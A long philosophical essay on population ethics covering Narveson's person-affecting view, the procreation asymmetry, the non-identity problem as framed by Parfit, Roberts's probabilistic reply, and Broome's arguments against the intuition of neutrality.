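# Person-affecting views, the procreation asymmetry and the non-identity problem

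## What does it mean to favour making people happy but not making happy people?

Person-affecting views are positions in population ethics, the part of moral philosophy about how many people should exist and who they should be. They hold that nothing is bad unless it is bad for some person. Their main rival is the total view, or totalism, which holds that one outcome is better than another if it contains more total wellbeing, whoever has it. The two disagree most sharply about creating new people. Philosophers call a life worth living if it contains more good than bad for the person who lives it. Here, "happy" people are those whose lives are worth living, and "miserable" people are those whose lives contain more bad than good. On the total view, adding a happy person improves the world, just as making an existing person happier does. On most person-affecting views, not creating a happy person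 is no loss, because someone who never exists misses nothing.

The modern debate grew out of an objection to utilitarianism. Critics argued that if we ought to produce as much happiness as we can, then we ought to have as many children as possible, so long as each child's happiness would exceed its misery. In *Utilitarianism and New Generations* (1967), the philosopher Jan Narveson tried to show that utilitarianism implies no such duty. He was sympathetic to utilitarianism and thought the critics had attributed to it a total view that Bentham and Mill never held.

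### Narveson's argument

Narveson began by setting aside a child's effects on other people. A child might delight its parents or bring peace to the world, and a utilitarian can count these effects. Narveson wanted to know whether the child's own happiness gives anyone a moral reason to create it.

The classical formula, "the greatest happiness of the greatest number", does not require us to aim at both the greatest happiness and the greatest number. Narveson restated it as "everyone should be as happy as possible". In logical form, this means that for any x, if x is a person who exists, x should be as happy as possible. The formula applies to whoever exists and does not require us to create more people. This reading rests on the view that utilitarian duties depend on how our acts affect other people, so for any duty, it must be possible to say on whose account it arises.

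Narveson thought that nobody can pick out an unconceived child by name. Suppose we replace x with "Hiram Jones" in the inference "x would be happy if born, therefore x ought to be born". If "Hiram Jones" names somebody, then Jones is born at some time, and there is no question whether he ought to be. If it names nobody, it isn't a name. A description such as "someone who would bring peace to the world" does make sense, but then the reason for having the child is what the child would do for others.

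Narveson rejected the suggestion that a couple has reason to have a happy child because the child would raise the general happiness. A happy child can raise the average. If N people have a total happiness of H and an average, H/N, of 1, adding a child whose happiness is 2 brings the average to (H + 2)/(N + 1), which is slightly more than 1. In Narveson's story, the king of a country called Fervia announces that the general happiness of the Fervians will soon rise, because a city of extremely happy Martians is about to become part of Fervia. The average does rise, but no Fervian who heard the announcement is any better off. The king uses "Fervians" for the existing population when he makes the promise and for a larger group, which includes the Martians, when he claims success.

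The story is weaker than it looks as a reply to the total view. The Martians were happy before the annexation, so a totalist can be as unimpressed by the king as the Fervians are. Moving the Martians inside the border adds no happiness to the universe, whereas the birth of a happy child does. The argument therefore depends mainly on Narveson's next question, which is whose happiness has been increased. The existing population is as happy as it was. The child is happy, but being born has not made it happier, because there is no earlier, unborn condition of the child to compare with. Narveson concluded that if nobody's happiness has increased, there is no moral reason of this kind to have the child.

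A totalist will still say that the world is better. The utilitarian J. J. C. Smart, whom Narveson quotes, preferred a universe of two million happy beings to a universe of one million equally happy ones, and admitted that he did not know how to argue with someone who disagreed. Narveson replied that there was nothing to argue about, since the size of population one likes is a matter of taste. In his view, moral reasons arise from people we can benefit or injure. A moral duty to add people would therefore require us to go out of our way to create duties for ourselves, and nobody thinks that the duty to keep our promises requires us to make as many as possible.

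That comparison will persuade mainly those who already agree. A totalist wants the larger universe for the happiness in it, and the extra duties are a by-product. McMahan (1981) made this point in *Problems of Population Theory* against Gregory Kavka, who had used promising in a similar way while also holding that extra happy people have value. If they do have value, there is a reason to create them that has no counterpart in promising, and the analogy fails.

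If being born cannot make a child happier, it seems that it cannot make a child more miserable either. Narveson accepted this but still held that a couple who can foresee that their child would be miserable have a duty not to have it. His argument is based on how people keep and break general rules. People comply with the rule "for every person, if that person is suffering, relieve the suffering" if they relieve the sufferer or if there is no sufferer to relieve. They break it only if someone exists who suffers and whom they have failed to help. If Jones has no son, he breaks no duty by staying childless, because there is no son whom he is failing to make happy. If the Smiths have a child with a painful hereditary disease, they have broken a duty, because the child exists and suffers, and they could have prevented that suffering.

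Together these verdicts make up the procreation asymmetry, the view that it is wrong to create a miserable person but not wrong to decline to create a happy one, other things equal. The name comes from McMahan, who described the asymmetry in terms of reasons. If a life would be worse than no life at all, that is a strong reason against creating it, but if it would be worth living, that is at most a weak reason to create it.

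Narveson noticed that if we had a duty to make everyone as happy as possible, parents would break it by having any child who fell short of the greatest possible happiness, as nearly every child does. He took this as an argument against there being such a duty. But he had started from the formula "everyone should be as happy as possible", and without it his derivation of the asymmetry rests only on duties about suffering. Someone who doubts the asymmetry may fairly ask why those duties survive when the duty about happiness does not. McMahan found a related problem in a version of the theory that Narveson published in 1978, which counts the "cost" of a birth to the newcomer while denying that conception can harm anyone. Either the cost is a harm to the newcomer after all, or it is just more misery in the world, and a principle that counts misery in that way is no longer person-affecting. Later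 philosophers have looked for better explanations of the asymmetry.

Narveson concluded that a universe with people in it is not, as such, morally better than one without. We may prefer the universe with people, especially since we could not live in the other, but he held that this preference is not a moral one. In his view, if people exist, we have duties towards them, but we have no duty to ensure that people exist.

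### The slogan and its later history

In "Moral Problems of Population" (*The Monist*, 1973), Narveson summed this up in a now widely quoted sentence: "We are in favour of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people." The philosopher John Broome (2005) called this our most common intuition and named it the intuition of neutrality. As a claim about value, neutrality means that adding a happy person makes an outcome neither better nor worse. Broome illustrates the intuition with a couple who could have a child with a good life but decide that their own lives will go better without one. Few people would think that the couple act wrongly. We also think that the good life the child would have had gave them no reason to have the child, not even one outweighed by their own interests.

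Some philosophers disagree. In *Adding Happy People*, Pummer holds that we have about as much reason to create trillions of happy lives on other planets as to prevent trillions of miserable ones.

Narveson later moved some distance from the slogan. By the time he wrote *Population and Having Children Now* (2017), he had long since given up utilitarianism, but he kept his original "insight" that parents confer no benefit on a child by creating it, because there is no one there to receive it. Yet he also wrote that the existence of people leading good lives is normally a good thing, and so some reason to have them, though he denied that anyone may compel or forbid procreation on that ground. In 1967 he had held that parents who foresee that a child will be miserable have a duty not to have it, but he now denied that foreseeing a bad life is enough to rule out having the child. He held that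 creating a person does not harm that person, and he mainly criticised parents who leave others to bear the costs of a child they cannot provide for. He did mention in passing that a baby who will foreseeably have a horrible and quickly fatal disease is a different case.

### Outcomes, acts and kinds of choice

The 2017 position is coherent only because the person-affecting idea comes in two forms, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* combines in a single formulation:

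- About outcomes: one outcome is worse than another only if it is worse for, or otherwise bad for, some person.
- About acts: an act is wrong only if it is worse for, or otherwise bad for, some person.

Someone can accept the claim about acts and reject the claim about outcomes, holding that a world with more happy people is better but that nobody does wrong by failing to produce it. Both claims state only a necessary condition, so they rule out some complaints but leave open which of the rest are good ones. Parfit, in *On Doing the Best for Our Children* (1976), contrasted person-affecting principles with "impersonal" ones such as "we ought to increase happiness", which mention no one in particular.

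In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit also sorted choices by their effect on who exists. In a same-people choice, the same individuals exist whatever we do. For example, a wowho plans to conceive in a few months can take a treatment now that will spare the child a disability. In a same-number choice, the same number of people exist either way, but they are different people, as when a couple can conceive this month or wait and have a different child. These choices raise the non-identity problem, because the child born under the worse option would not otherwise have existed. In a different-number choice, the number of people who exist depends on what we do. Narveson's 1967 argument concerned different-number choices.

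The total view's most notorious consequence also arises in different-number choices. On this view, any large population of people with excellent lives is worse than some far larger population whose members all have lives barely worth living, because enough small amounts of wellbeing add up to a greater sum. Parfit named this the Repugnant Conclusion, and people are drawn to rivals of the total view mainly in the hope of avoiding it.

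Parfit observed that a person-affecting principle avoids the total view only if we assume that conceiving a person cannot benefit that person. If there are existential benefits, meaning goods that people receive by being caused to exist with lives worth living, then doing what is best for people may lead back to the total view.

### How many people share the intuition?

Broome's remark about our most common intuition is partly a claim about psychology, and the evidence so far goes against it. In *Population ethical intuitions*, Caviola, Althaus and colleagues (2022) asked 157 Americans to imagine a world of one million people whose lives were exactly neutral on a scale from −100 (the worst suffering) to +100 (the greatest bliss). Participants rated how the world would change if it gained one person at +100 and, separately, one person at −100, from 1 ("much worse") through 4 ("equally good")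 to 7 ("much better"). In a follow-up, 369 people each judged adding either a happy or an unhappy person to either an empty world or a world of ten billion people with neutral lives.

| World before the addition | Mean rating, happy person added | Mean rating, unhappy person added |
|---|---|---|
| One million neutral people | 5.06 | 3.08 |
| Nobody | 5.64 | 2.38 |
| Ten billion neutral people | 4.74 | 3.14 |

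Participants judged adding a happy person to be an improvement in every condition. Had they been neutral, their mean rating would have been close to 4. Caviola and colleagues found no significant difference between how good participants thought this was and how bad they thought it was to add an unhappy person. This surprised the researchers, because people in other experiments had given suffering more weight than happiness. Even when told that happiness and suffering were equally intense, participants on average wanted about 62 per cent of a population to be happy before they would call its existence good overall.

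These ratings do not show that the participants are totalists. Every happy newcomer was far above the existing average, so someone who cares about average happiness would give the same answers. In a further experiment with 789 people, those who judged happy civilisations preferred ten thousand inhabitants to one thousand, but slightly preferred one billion to ten billion. Averages also hide differences between individuals, and a mean of 4.74 is compatible with many people answering exactly 4. David Reinstein, summarising two expert reviews commissioned by The Unjournal, a group that organises public evaluations of research, reports similar worries. One reviewer, Stijn Bruers, had only weak confidence in the result and expected answers to change with the range of population sizes offered. Reinstein looked for follow-up studies and found none.

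The economist Dean Spears (2019), in *The Asymmetry of Population Ethics*, asked about moral reasons rather than the value of worlds. Respondents read about a couple who had two children and were undecided about a third, then said whether various facts would count morally for or against having the child. Nearly three-quarters said both that the prospect of a very good life would count in favour and that the prospect of a very bad life would count against. Only 12.5 per cent of 232 respondents in one survey, and 15.1 per cent of 186 in another, gave answers that fit the asymmetry.

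Aaron (2022), in *Reply to Spears's 'The Asymmetry of Population Ethics'*, argues that the design cannot support the conclusion. A happy child may bring joy to its siblings. Learning that the child will be happy may also remove the parents' fears about illness, or weaken other reasons against having it, without being a reason in favour, and the survey gave respondents no way to say so. He adds that in Spears's later experiments, which asked each respondent about only one quality of life, at most about 47 per cent counted even the best possible life in favour of having the child.

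The point about siblings has less force against Caviola and colleagues, because their empty world contained no one else to benefit and received the most favourable rating. But they asked about outcomes, and Spears explicitly did not ask about permissibility. A respondent could see a reason to have the happy child and still agree with Broome that a couple who stay childless do nothing wrong.

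## Can an act be wrong if it is worse for no one?

Narveson's argument was about whether to add a person. The non-identity problem is about choices that determine which person will exist. Some of these choices seem clearly wrong even though they are worse for no one.

The non-identity problem starts from the fact that each of us grew from a particular egg and sperm (Parfit 1984, *The Non-Identity Problem*). If your parents had conceived a child more than a month earlier or later than they conceived you, that child would have grown from different cells, and you would never have existed. Even a few seconds' delay would almost certainly have let a different sperm reach the same egg. Parfit chose the longer interval because some people might think that a child from the same egg and a different sperm could still have been you.

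His best-known example is a 14-year-old girl who decides to have a child. Because she is so young, she gives the child a bad start, which affects him throughout his life, though his life is worth living. If she had waited several years, she would have had a different child and given that child a better start. The argument that she does nothing wrong runs as follows:

1. Who a person is depends on when that person's parents conceive.
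2. The girl's choice changes when she conceives, and so which child she has.
3. The child she has now will have a life worth living.
4. If she had waited, this child would never have existed, which would not have been better for him. If her choice affects nobody else, it is worse for no one.
5. An act is wrong only if it is worse for someone.
6. Therefore the girl does not act wrongly.

Step 4 holds whether or not people can benefit from being caused to exist, since the girl has either benefited her child or at least not made him worse off. Step 5 is the strictest form of the person-affecting claim about acts. Parfit (2017), in *Future People, the Non-Identity Problem, and Person-Affecting Principles*, calls such principles "narrow" because they count only what is worse for a person than an alternative would have been.

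The same argument applies to whole societies. In Parfit's case Depletion, a community uses up resources instead of conserving them. For two centuries, people live slightly better than people would have lived under Conservation, and then for many centuries they live much worse. But the two policies lead people to marry different partners and to conceive at different times. After a century or two, nobody alive would have existed under the other policy. Parfit asks how many of us could claim that we would have been born if no one had invented railways and cars. If the later people have lives worth living, Depletion is worse for none of them.

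### Principle Q and the No Difference View

Most people who consider these cases still think that the girl should have waited and that there is a moral reason against Depletion. Parfit agreed, and in 1984 he proposed the Same Number Quality Claim, or Q. According to Q, if two outcomes would contain the same number of people, the one with the lower quality of life is worse, whether or not the people in them are the same. Q implies that it would have been better if the girl had waited.

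Q also implies that, once her son is born, it would have been better if another child had existed instead of him. Parfit accepted this and thought that the son could too, since it doesn't mean that his existence is bad or that his mother ought to regret having him. But Q applies only when the same number of people would exist in either outcome, so it is at best part of an answer. Parfit later preferred a "wide" person-affecting principle, which also counts how good an outcome is for people who exist only in that outcome.

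Someone who accepts Q can still ask whether a bad effect matters less when it is worse for nobody. Parfit tested this with two medical programmes, when there is money for only one. The first would test pregnant women for a condition that handicaps the child they are carrying, and treat those who have it. The second would test women before they conceive, and tell those with a different condition to wait until it passes, which always happens within two months. Either programme would result in 1,000 healthy children a year instead of 1,000 handicapped ones, and the handicap is the same in both cases. If we cancel the first programme, there will be handicapped people whom we could have cured, whereas if we cancel the second, the handicapped people will owe their existence to our decision.

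Parfit judged the programmes equally worthwhile. He held the No Difference View, on which it makes no moral difference that a bad effect is worse for no one. Many others hold a Two-Tier View, on which there is a reason against causing such effects, but a weaker one than if the effects were worse for particular people. Someone who holds that view would fund the pregnancy tests, and might do so even if the other programme achieved slightly more.

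Parfit argued that the people we could have cured would be no worse off than the second group, and would have no stronger claim to a cure. If we could cure the second group, he said, they would have an equal claim. A Two-Tier theorist can agree, but reply that we can't cure them, because without the handicap they would not exist. So the argument will not persuade someone who thinks that a person's claim to help depends on whether they can receive it.

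### Ruth, Sarah and Clare

In his 2017 article Parfit compared three women. Ruth is pregnant, and her child has a disease that will kill it at forty. A painless treatment would let the child live to eighty, but she refuses it. Sarah wants a child, but any child she conceives will have the disease and live to forty. There is no child she could adopt, and a life of forty years is likely to be well worth living. If Clare conceives now, her child will live to forty. She could wait two months and have a different child, who would live to eighty, but she doesn't.

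Ruth's refusal is much worse for her child and is clearly wrong. Parfit thought most people would say that Clare also acts wrongly but Sarah does not. Yet Sarah and Clare both cause a child to exist with the same disease and the same good but short life. If we explain Clare's wrongdoing only by what she does to her child, we must therefore say that Sarah acts wrongly too.

This is a problem for philosophers who reject step 5 but keep the idea that a wrong act must be bad for someone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several of their proposals. James Woodward appeals to rights. In his example, a ticket agent refuses to sell Smith a seat because of his race, and the plane crashes, killing everyone on board. The refusal saved Smith's life but violated his right not to suffer discrimination. Similarly, in Gregory Kavka's example, a couple agree, for $50,000, to conceive a child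 and hand it over as a slave. The child has a life worth living and would not have existed without the contract, but the couple have violated its right not to be a slave.

Others argue that an act can be wrong because it harms someone, even if it leaves no one worse off overall. Seana Shiffrin imagines that someone drops a gold bar from the sky as a gift and it hits you on the head. The gold may more than make up for the injury, but the injury is still a harm. Elizabeth Harman argues that an act harms a child if it causes pain, disease, disability or death, even if the child could not have existed without these things.

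These proposals may explain what is wrong with selling a child into slavery, but they explain Clare's case less well. If a child has a right not to be born with a fatal disease, Sarah violates that right too, and if causing a child to have such a disease is a harm, Sarah causes the same harm.

A defender could answer that both women harm their children but only Sarah has a justification, because she could not have had a healthy child. This gives the right verdicts. Clare lacks that justification because she could have had a different child who would have lived longer, but the child she actually had would have gained nothing from that. In ordinary cases, the alternative matters because it would have spared the victim. For example, a surgeon who cuts more deeply than necessary could have cut the same patient less. Parfit concluded that an act can be wrong partly because of what another act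 would have done for people who never exist.

Hallie Liberto's appeal to exploitation distinguishes the couple who sell their child from an enslaved couple who cannot escape and whose child will also be born a slave. Only the first couple exploit their child. But Clare need not gain anything at her child's expense, so exploitation does not explain her case.

Parfit had an earlier objection to the appeal to rights. A man whose mother was 14 when he was born wrote to *The Times*, angry that a politician had welcomed a fall in teenage pregnancies. His early years had been hard, but he was glad to be alive. Parfit argued that if this man had a right to a better start, he could say that he waived it. David Velleman replies that being glad to be alive does not waive a right of this kind. Parfit admitted that not everyone who lived after Depletion would waive their rights, so rights may give us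 some objection to it. In a milder version of the case, later generations live much better than we do, but not as well as others would have lived under Conservation. Rights give us no objection there, because no plausible theory gives those generations a right to even better lives.

### "Her child" as a description

We might have told the 14-year-old girl that waiting would be better for her child. This is true if "her child" means whichever child she has, just as "the winner" can mean whoever wins. Caspar Hare defends a notion of harm based on this reading, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. An act can then be worse for "her child" even though no particular child is worse off.

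Unlike the appeals to rights and harm, this distinguishes Clare from Sarah, because only Clare could have arranged for "her child" to live to eighty.

Parfit's answer was that the words "her child" no longer refer to anyone in particular. He drew an analogy with a general, who can make sure his side always wins by winning battles or by changing sides whenever he is about to lose, though only the first shows military skill. Similarly, we can make things go better for "her child" by helping a child or by replacing it with another. Ordinary concern for people supports helping them, but it does not obviously support replacing them. Hare's reply gives Clare a reason to wait, but it does not explain why someone who cares only about effects on particular people should accept that reason, which seems close to a restatement of Q.

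### Accepting the conclusion

David Boonin accepts that these acts are not wrong. In his example, which Crisp quotes in *Impersonality and Non-identity*, a woman called Wilma will have a child with a serious disability but a life worth living if she conceives now. If she first takes a tiny pill once a day for two months, she will have a healthy child. The pill is free and has no side effects, but Wilma does not want the bother. Boonin grants that it is implausible to say that she does nothing wrong. He finds this conclusion even harder to accept when a wealthy society adopts an energy policy that makes its members slightly better off but is likely to kill tens of thousands of people five hundred years later. Those people would not have existed under a safer policy.

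Boonin tries to make these conclusions easier to believe. In most of life, people who are badly off are worse off than they might have been. He suggests that we assume the same in the rare cases where it is false, and so see a wrong that isn't there. But philosophers who have had this distinction in mind for decades still judge Depletion wrong. Boonin also compares Wilma to people who could save a distant child's life by giving a modest sum to an aid agency. Most of us think it would be better if they gave the money, but that they do no wrong by keeping it.

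Parfit replied that the comparison changes the subject. The aid case raises the question of how much we must sacrifice for others. To test whether an act can be wrong when it is worse for no one, we should suppose that the better alternative costs nobody anything, violates no rights and has no other moral flaw. Parfit claimed that in such a case it is wrong to do what makes things go much worse, and he found this more plausible than Boonin's principle. (Parfit died before he could revise the article, and an editorial note adds that Boonin did not regard the aid case as his main example.)

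This reply is strong against Boonin, because he agrees that Wilma's choice makes things go much worse and denies only that it is wrong. If the better choice would have required no sacrifice, it is hard to see what excuses her. Someone who also holds the person-affecting claim about outcomes can resist Parfit's reply at an earlier step, by denying that Wilma makes anything worse. That position is consistent, but it has the same implication for Depletion.

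### Roberts's reply from probability

Melinda Roberts rejects step 4 for many of the best-known cases. She thinks that the people who live after Depletion are worse off than they could have been, and that others miss this because they make an error about probability.

Roberts (2016), in *Modal Ethics Part I*, discusses a case from Kavka. Luc takes a pill for a mild, brief euphoria, knowing that it damages any child conceived afterwards. He then conceives Andy, who has an impairment but a life worth living. If Luc had not taken the pill, he would have conceived at a slightly different time and had a different, healthier child. The case is usually presented with only these two outcomes. Roberts adds a third, in which Luc takes an aspirin at the same moment and with the same movements, everything afterwards happens at the same time and in the same way, and he conceives Andy without the impairment.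 No law of nature prevents this, since the pill is not a fertility drug. Luc is very unlikely to bring about this outcome, but he can, just as someone who does not know the combination of a safe can still turn the dial to the right numbers.

Critics may say that this third outcome is irrelevant because it is not what would otherwise have happened. Roberts replies that what I could have done for someone matters too, not only what I would have done. Suppose I shoot Harry in the arm, and would otherwise have shot him in the heart. I have still wronged him if I could have refrained from shooting.

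A second objection is that Andy's chance of existing after the aspirin is so small that we can ignore it. Roberts agrees that small chances sometimes justify ignoring an option. A patient offered a treatment that will very probably give her a good life can reasonably ignore one that offers a slightly better life but almost no chance of survival. But if both treatments are equally unlikely to work, she should choose the one with the better result. Likewise, anyone would prefer a tiny chance of a billion dollars to the same tiny chance of a million.

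She argues that Luc's choice is of this second kind. Just before he chooses, Andy is extremely unlikely to exist whatever Luc does. For Andy to exist, Luc must not only decide to take the pill but also take it in exactly the right way and then conceive at exactly the right moment. If he takes the pill and then leaves on a trip around the world, Andy will not exist. We overlook this because the story tells us that Andy was born.

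Suppose, for illustration, that Andy has a one in a million chance of existing on either choice, and that his lifetime wellbeing would be 10 with the impairment and 30 without it. If we count outcomes in which he never exists as zero, his expected wellbeing is his chance of existing multiplied by his wellbeing if he exists.

| Luc's choice | Andy's chance of existing | Wellbeing if he exists | Expected wellbeing |
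|---|---|---|---|
| Pill | 1 in 1,000,000 | 10 | 0.00001 |
| Aspirin | 1 in 1,000,000 | 30 | 0.00003 |

The aspirin is three times as good for Andy in expectation. The non-identity argument appears to succeed because it compares the 10 that Andy actually gets from the pill with the 0.00003 that he could have expected from the aspirin. Roberts calls this the non-identity fallacy. We should compare actual wellbeing with actual wellbeing (10 with 30), or expected with expected, and either way the pill is worse for Andy. Roberts had already applied this reasoning to Depletion in *The Non-identity Fallacy* (2007).

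She builds the point into a revised person-affecting principle, on which an act is wrong only if the agent could have chosen an alternative that is better, in both actual and expected wellbeing, for someone who does or will exist. This condition is necessary but not sufficient, so Roberts needs a further principle to show that Luc acts wrongly, such as that an act is wrong if another available outcome contains the same people and is better for someone and worse for no one. The restriction to people who exist in the outcome fits her wider view, which she calls variabilism in *Scholarship*, an online summary of her work. Variabilism holds that everyone matters, but that a person's loss counts only in outcomes where that person exists.

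### Her critics, and the cases she leaves out

In *Roberts on Depletion*, Greene accepts that an agent who knows so little about the future should treat the chances as equal, but objects that the resulting harm is many orders of magnitude too small. In the example above, the pill lowers Andy's expected wellbeing by 0.00002, whereas the loss that troubles us is 20, a million times as much. The ratio is the same however many victims there are. If a billion people each lose 0.00002, the total is 20,000, but if each loses 20, it is 20 billion.

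Roberts could point to the actual loss of 20, since her principle requires a loss of both kinds. But Luc had only a one-in-a-million chance of sparing Andy that loss by choosing the aspirin, because the child who benefited would almost certainly have been someone else. Greene's objection therefore seems to me the most damaging, because Roberts may have found someone for whom the act is worse, but not a harm large enough to explain how wrong Depletion seems.

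The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also lists Saul Smilansky and Jonas Harney among Roberts's critics. Another difficulty is that a comparative view requires the same person to exist under both acts. If a given person has a one-in-a-million chance of existing under each act, and the two chances are independent, the chance that the person would exist either way is one in a trillion. Roberts avoids multiplying the chances by working out the expected value of each act separately. This still leaves the original problem, that the people who live after Depletion would almost certainly not have lived after Conservation.

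Her reply also depends on the chances being roughly equal. Some fertility treatments make conception more likely but carry a risk to the child. If such a treatment gave a particular child a four-in-a-million chance of a life at 10, the child's expected wellbeing would be 0.00004, more than the 0.00003 expected from a safer but less effective treatment. Roberts doubts that using the riskier treatment is clearly wrong if nothing better is available for the child and nobody else suffers.

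In other cases the flaw is unavoidable for that child. Parents may conceive a child with an incurable genetic condition. The 14-year-old girl is in a similar position. She could not have had the same child by waiting until she was grown, because she would have conceived from a different egg. Clare also could not have given the child she conceived a longer life.

Roberts holds that an act is permissible if it gives everyone who will ever exist as much wellbeing as the agent could have given them. She adds that real cases are seldom so simple, since a birth usually affects other people, and that we all come into existence with some genetic burden. But where nobody else is affected, her principles imply the same verdict for Clare as for Sarah. She agrees with Boonin on these cases. Anyone confident that Clare should have waited will need a principle that counts the forty extra years another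 child would have had.

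## Can a person-affecting principle rank outcomes consistently?

Parfit thought that a principle could count those forty years and still be person-affecting. In his last article, Parfit contrasted two principles about outcomes:

- The Weak Narrow Principle: an outcome is in one way worse than another if it is worse for people.
- The Wide Principle: an outcome is in one way worse than another if it is less good for the people in it than the other would be for the people in that one.

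The narrow principle is "weak" because it allows that other things can make an outcome worse too. The two principles agree whenever the same people exist in both outcomes, since whatever is worse for those people is also less good for them. They differ when someone exists in only one outcome. Clare's choice is worse for no one, so the narrow principle provides no objection to it, but the wide principle does, because forty years of life are less good for her child than eighty would have been for the child she could have had instead.

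Parfit also argued that the narrow principle contradicts itself in cases where it applies. His Case Two has three possible outcomes, and it assumes that each extra year of life is an equal benefit and that nothing else matters morally.

| Outcome | Tom lives to | Dick lives to | Harry lives to |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 80 | never exists |
| B | 80 | never exists | 60 |
| C | never exists | 60 | 80 |

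Tom is the only person who exists in both A and B, and he lives twenty fewer years in A than in B. Dick's eighty years in A do not make up for this, because on the narrow view A is not better for Dick than an outcome in which he never exists. So A is worse than B. By the same reasoning, B is worse than C because of Harry, and C is worse than A because of Dick. Each outcome is therefore worse than one of the others, and moving from A to B, then to C, and then back to A would improve the world at every step.

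This violates transitivity, the rule that if one thing is worse than a second, and the second is worse than a third, the first is worse than the third. Parfit admitted that some comparisons break the rule without contradiction. For example, one football team may always beat another, which always beats a third, which always beats the first. But if "worse" worked like this for outcomes, it would be hard to know what we had reason to choose. The Wide Principle avoids this difficulty by counting all three outcomes as equally good, since each contains one life of eighty years and one of sixty.

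A narrow theorist can answer some cases, but not Case Two, by treating losses to particular people as one consideration among several. Suppose that in outcome D Mary lives to 70 and Kate to 50, while in E Kate lives to 60 and Ruth to 25. The narrow principle counts only Kate's ten years and ranks D below E. Someone who also gives some weight to existential benefits can reply that the difference between Mary's seventy years and Ruth's twenty-five matters more than Kate's ten. In Case Two the totals are equal, so any extra weight on Tom's loss puts A below B, and the cycle returns. This is why Parfit thought that the Two-Tier View, which gives existential benefits less weight than ordinary ones, is also inconsistent.

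### Temkin's reply

The philosopher Larry Temkin suggested that the ranking depends on which outcomes are possible. If we can bring about only A or B, then A is worse. If C is also possible, the three are equally good, because each is twenty years worse for one person than some alternative. The three verdicts that make up the cycle therefore never hold at the same time.

Parfit answered that the goodness of an outcome cannot depend on what we can bring about. It is better if ten people survive than if five do, whether or not anyone could have saved them. If A is worse than B, it is still worse than B when C becomes possible.

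The rightness of an act, by contrast, can depend on what else we could have done. We have no duty to risk our lives to save a stranger, but if we do take the risk and could save two strangers at no greater risk, it would be wrong to save only one. So Parfit proposed that Temkin restate his point as a claim about acts. If only A and B are possible, choosing A gives Tom a justified complaint, since he loses twenty years and nobody else is better off. If C is also possible, somebody could make the same complaint whatever we do. Then no one's complaint is justified, and we may be free to choose any of the three.

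Parfit's objection assumes that an outcome's goodness depends only on what the outcome is like in itself, which Temkin denies for some kinds of goodness. The claim about acts does not depend on who is right, and it may be all that a person-affecting theorist needs. But the claim means that we sometimes ought to do what makes things go worse. Parfit imagined choosing between an outcome in which Jack lives to 70 and a future person, Jane, lives to 80, and one in which Jack lives to 71 and a different future person, Sally, lives to 60. He thought the first outcome better. Yet if Jack is now 70 and about to die, it is plausible that we ought to give him the extra year. Parfit warned that if every generation favoured existing people in this way, the quality of life might keep falling until, together, we had ruined the planet.

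### Broome's argument against neutrality

Neutrality about creating happy people leads to a contradiction even when there is only one possible person. *Should We Value Population?* (Broome 2005) applies neutrality to a range of lives. We oppose creating miserable people, and some of us may favour creating extremely happy ones, but at many levels of wellbeing in between, adding a person seems neither good nor bad. Much practical reasoning relies on this. When economists estimate the value of safer roads, they count the benefit to the people whose lives are saved, but almost never the wellbeing of all the descendants those people will have.

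Suppose that levels 4 and 6 are both in the neutral range, and that adding a person would not affect anyone else. We can add no one, add a person at level 4, or add the same person at level 6.

1. If neutral additions leave the world exactly as good as before, adding the person at 4 is as good as adding no one.
2. For the same reason, adding the person at 6 is as good as adding no one.
3. So adding the person at 4 is as good as adding the person at 6.
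4. But these two outcomes contain the same people, and the second is better for one of them and worse for none. So the second is better.

The last two steps contradict each other. If "neutral" means "equally good", there can be at most one neutral level.

Broome (1996) explained in *The Welfare Economics of Population* why a single neutral level of wellbeing will not satisfy anyone drawn to the intuition that adding people is neutral. If the level is lower than a very good life, it is worth some sacrifice by existing people to create a person who would be above it. If the level is higher than a modestly good life, it is worth some sacrifice to prevent modestly good lives.

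A defender can instead claim that the outcomes are incomparable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good. Broome's example is Sartre's student, who had to choose between looking after his mother and joining the Free French. Any improvement to one of two equally good options makes it better than the other, but an improvement to one of two incomparable options need not. The defender can therefore say that adding the person at 6 is better than adding the person at 4, and that neither is better or worse than adding no one.

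Broome objects that this kind of neutrality is "greedy" because it can cancel real harms. In *Broome and the Intuition of Neutrality*, Rabinowicz (2009) gives a numerical version of the objection in which levels 1 and 3 are both in the neutral range.

| Outcome | Adam | Eve | Cain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without Cain | 3 | 4 | never exists |
| Cain added | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Eve and Cain equal | 3 | 3 | 3 |

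Adding Cain at level 1 is neutral, so the second outcome is not worse than the first. The third is better than the second, because Cain gains more than Eve loses and everyone ends up equal. So the third is not worse than the first. But the only differences between the third and the first are that Eve is worse off, which is bad, and that Cain exists, which is supposed to be neutral. Something bad and something neutral should add up to something bad, yet here Cain's existence has cancelled Eve's loss.

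The same thing could happen on a much larger scale. In *Climate Change and Population Ethics*, Broome cites an estimate that, in a pessimistic scenario, climate change will be killing about 7 million people a year by 2100. It will also change the size of the population, and a change in one generation tends to carry over into all later ones. In 2005 Broome concluded that if neutrality is greedy, this effect will probably neutralize the badness of the deaths, so global warming would count as neutral rather than bad. He thought this absurd and gave up neutrality as a claim about value, though he found the alternative almost as uncomfortable. Without neutrality, we must work out whether the effect on population is good or bad before we can say whether global warming is bad.

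Rabinowicz defends the retreat. On his account, two outcomes are incomparable when it is permissible to prefer either, and he does not think that greediness makes neutrality unacceptable. This is somewhat plausible for Adam and Eve. If we may prefer a world with Cain in it, perhaps we may still prefer it when Eve is slightly worse off there. It is much harder to believe that we may be indifferent to millions of deaths because the future will contain a different number of people.

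Broome suggests that part of the intuition may still hold as a claim about acts rather than outcomes. On this view, a couple who stay childless do no wrong even if having a child would have made the world better.

### Roberts's restricted neutrality

Roberts (2016), in *Modal Ethics*, tries to keep neutrality as a claim about outcomes. She accepts Broome's argument but points out that it shows only that adding a person at wellbeing level 4 and adding the same person at level 6 cannot both be exactly as good as adding no one, which still allows one of them to be.

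In Roberts's own example, a woman called Paula might never exist, exist at level 5, or exist at level 10. In Roberts's view, Paula's existence at 10 is neutral, but her existence at 5 makes the outcome worse than if she had never existed, because she could have had 10. This case has only one neutral level, so there is no contradiction, but the neutral level varies between cases. If Paula could have had at most 9, her existence at 9 would be neutral, and if she could have had 11, her existence at 10 would make the outcome worse.

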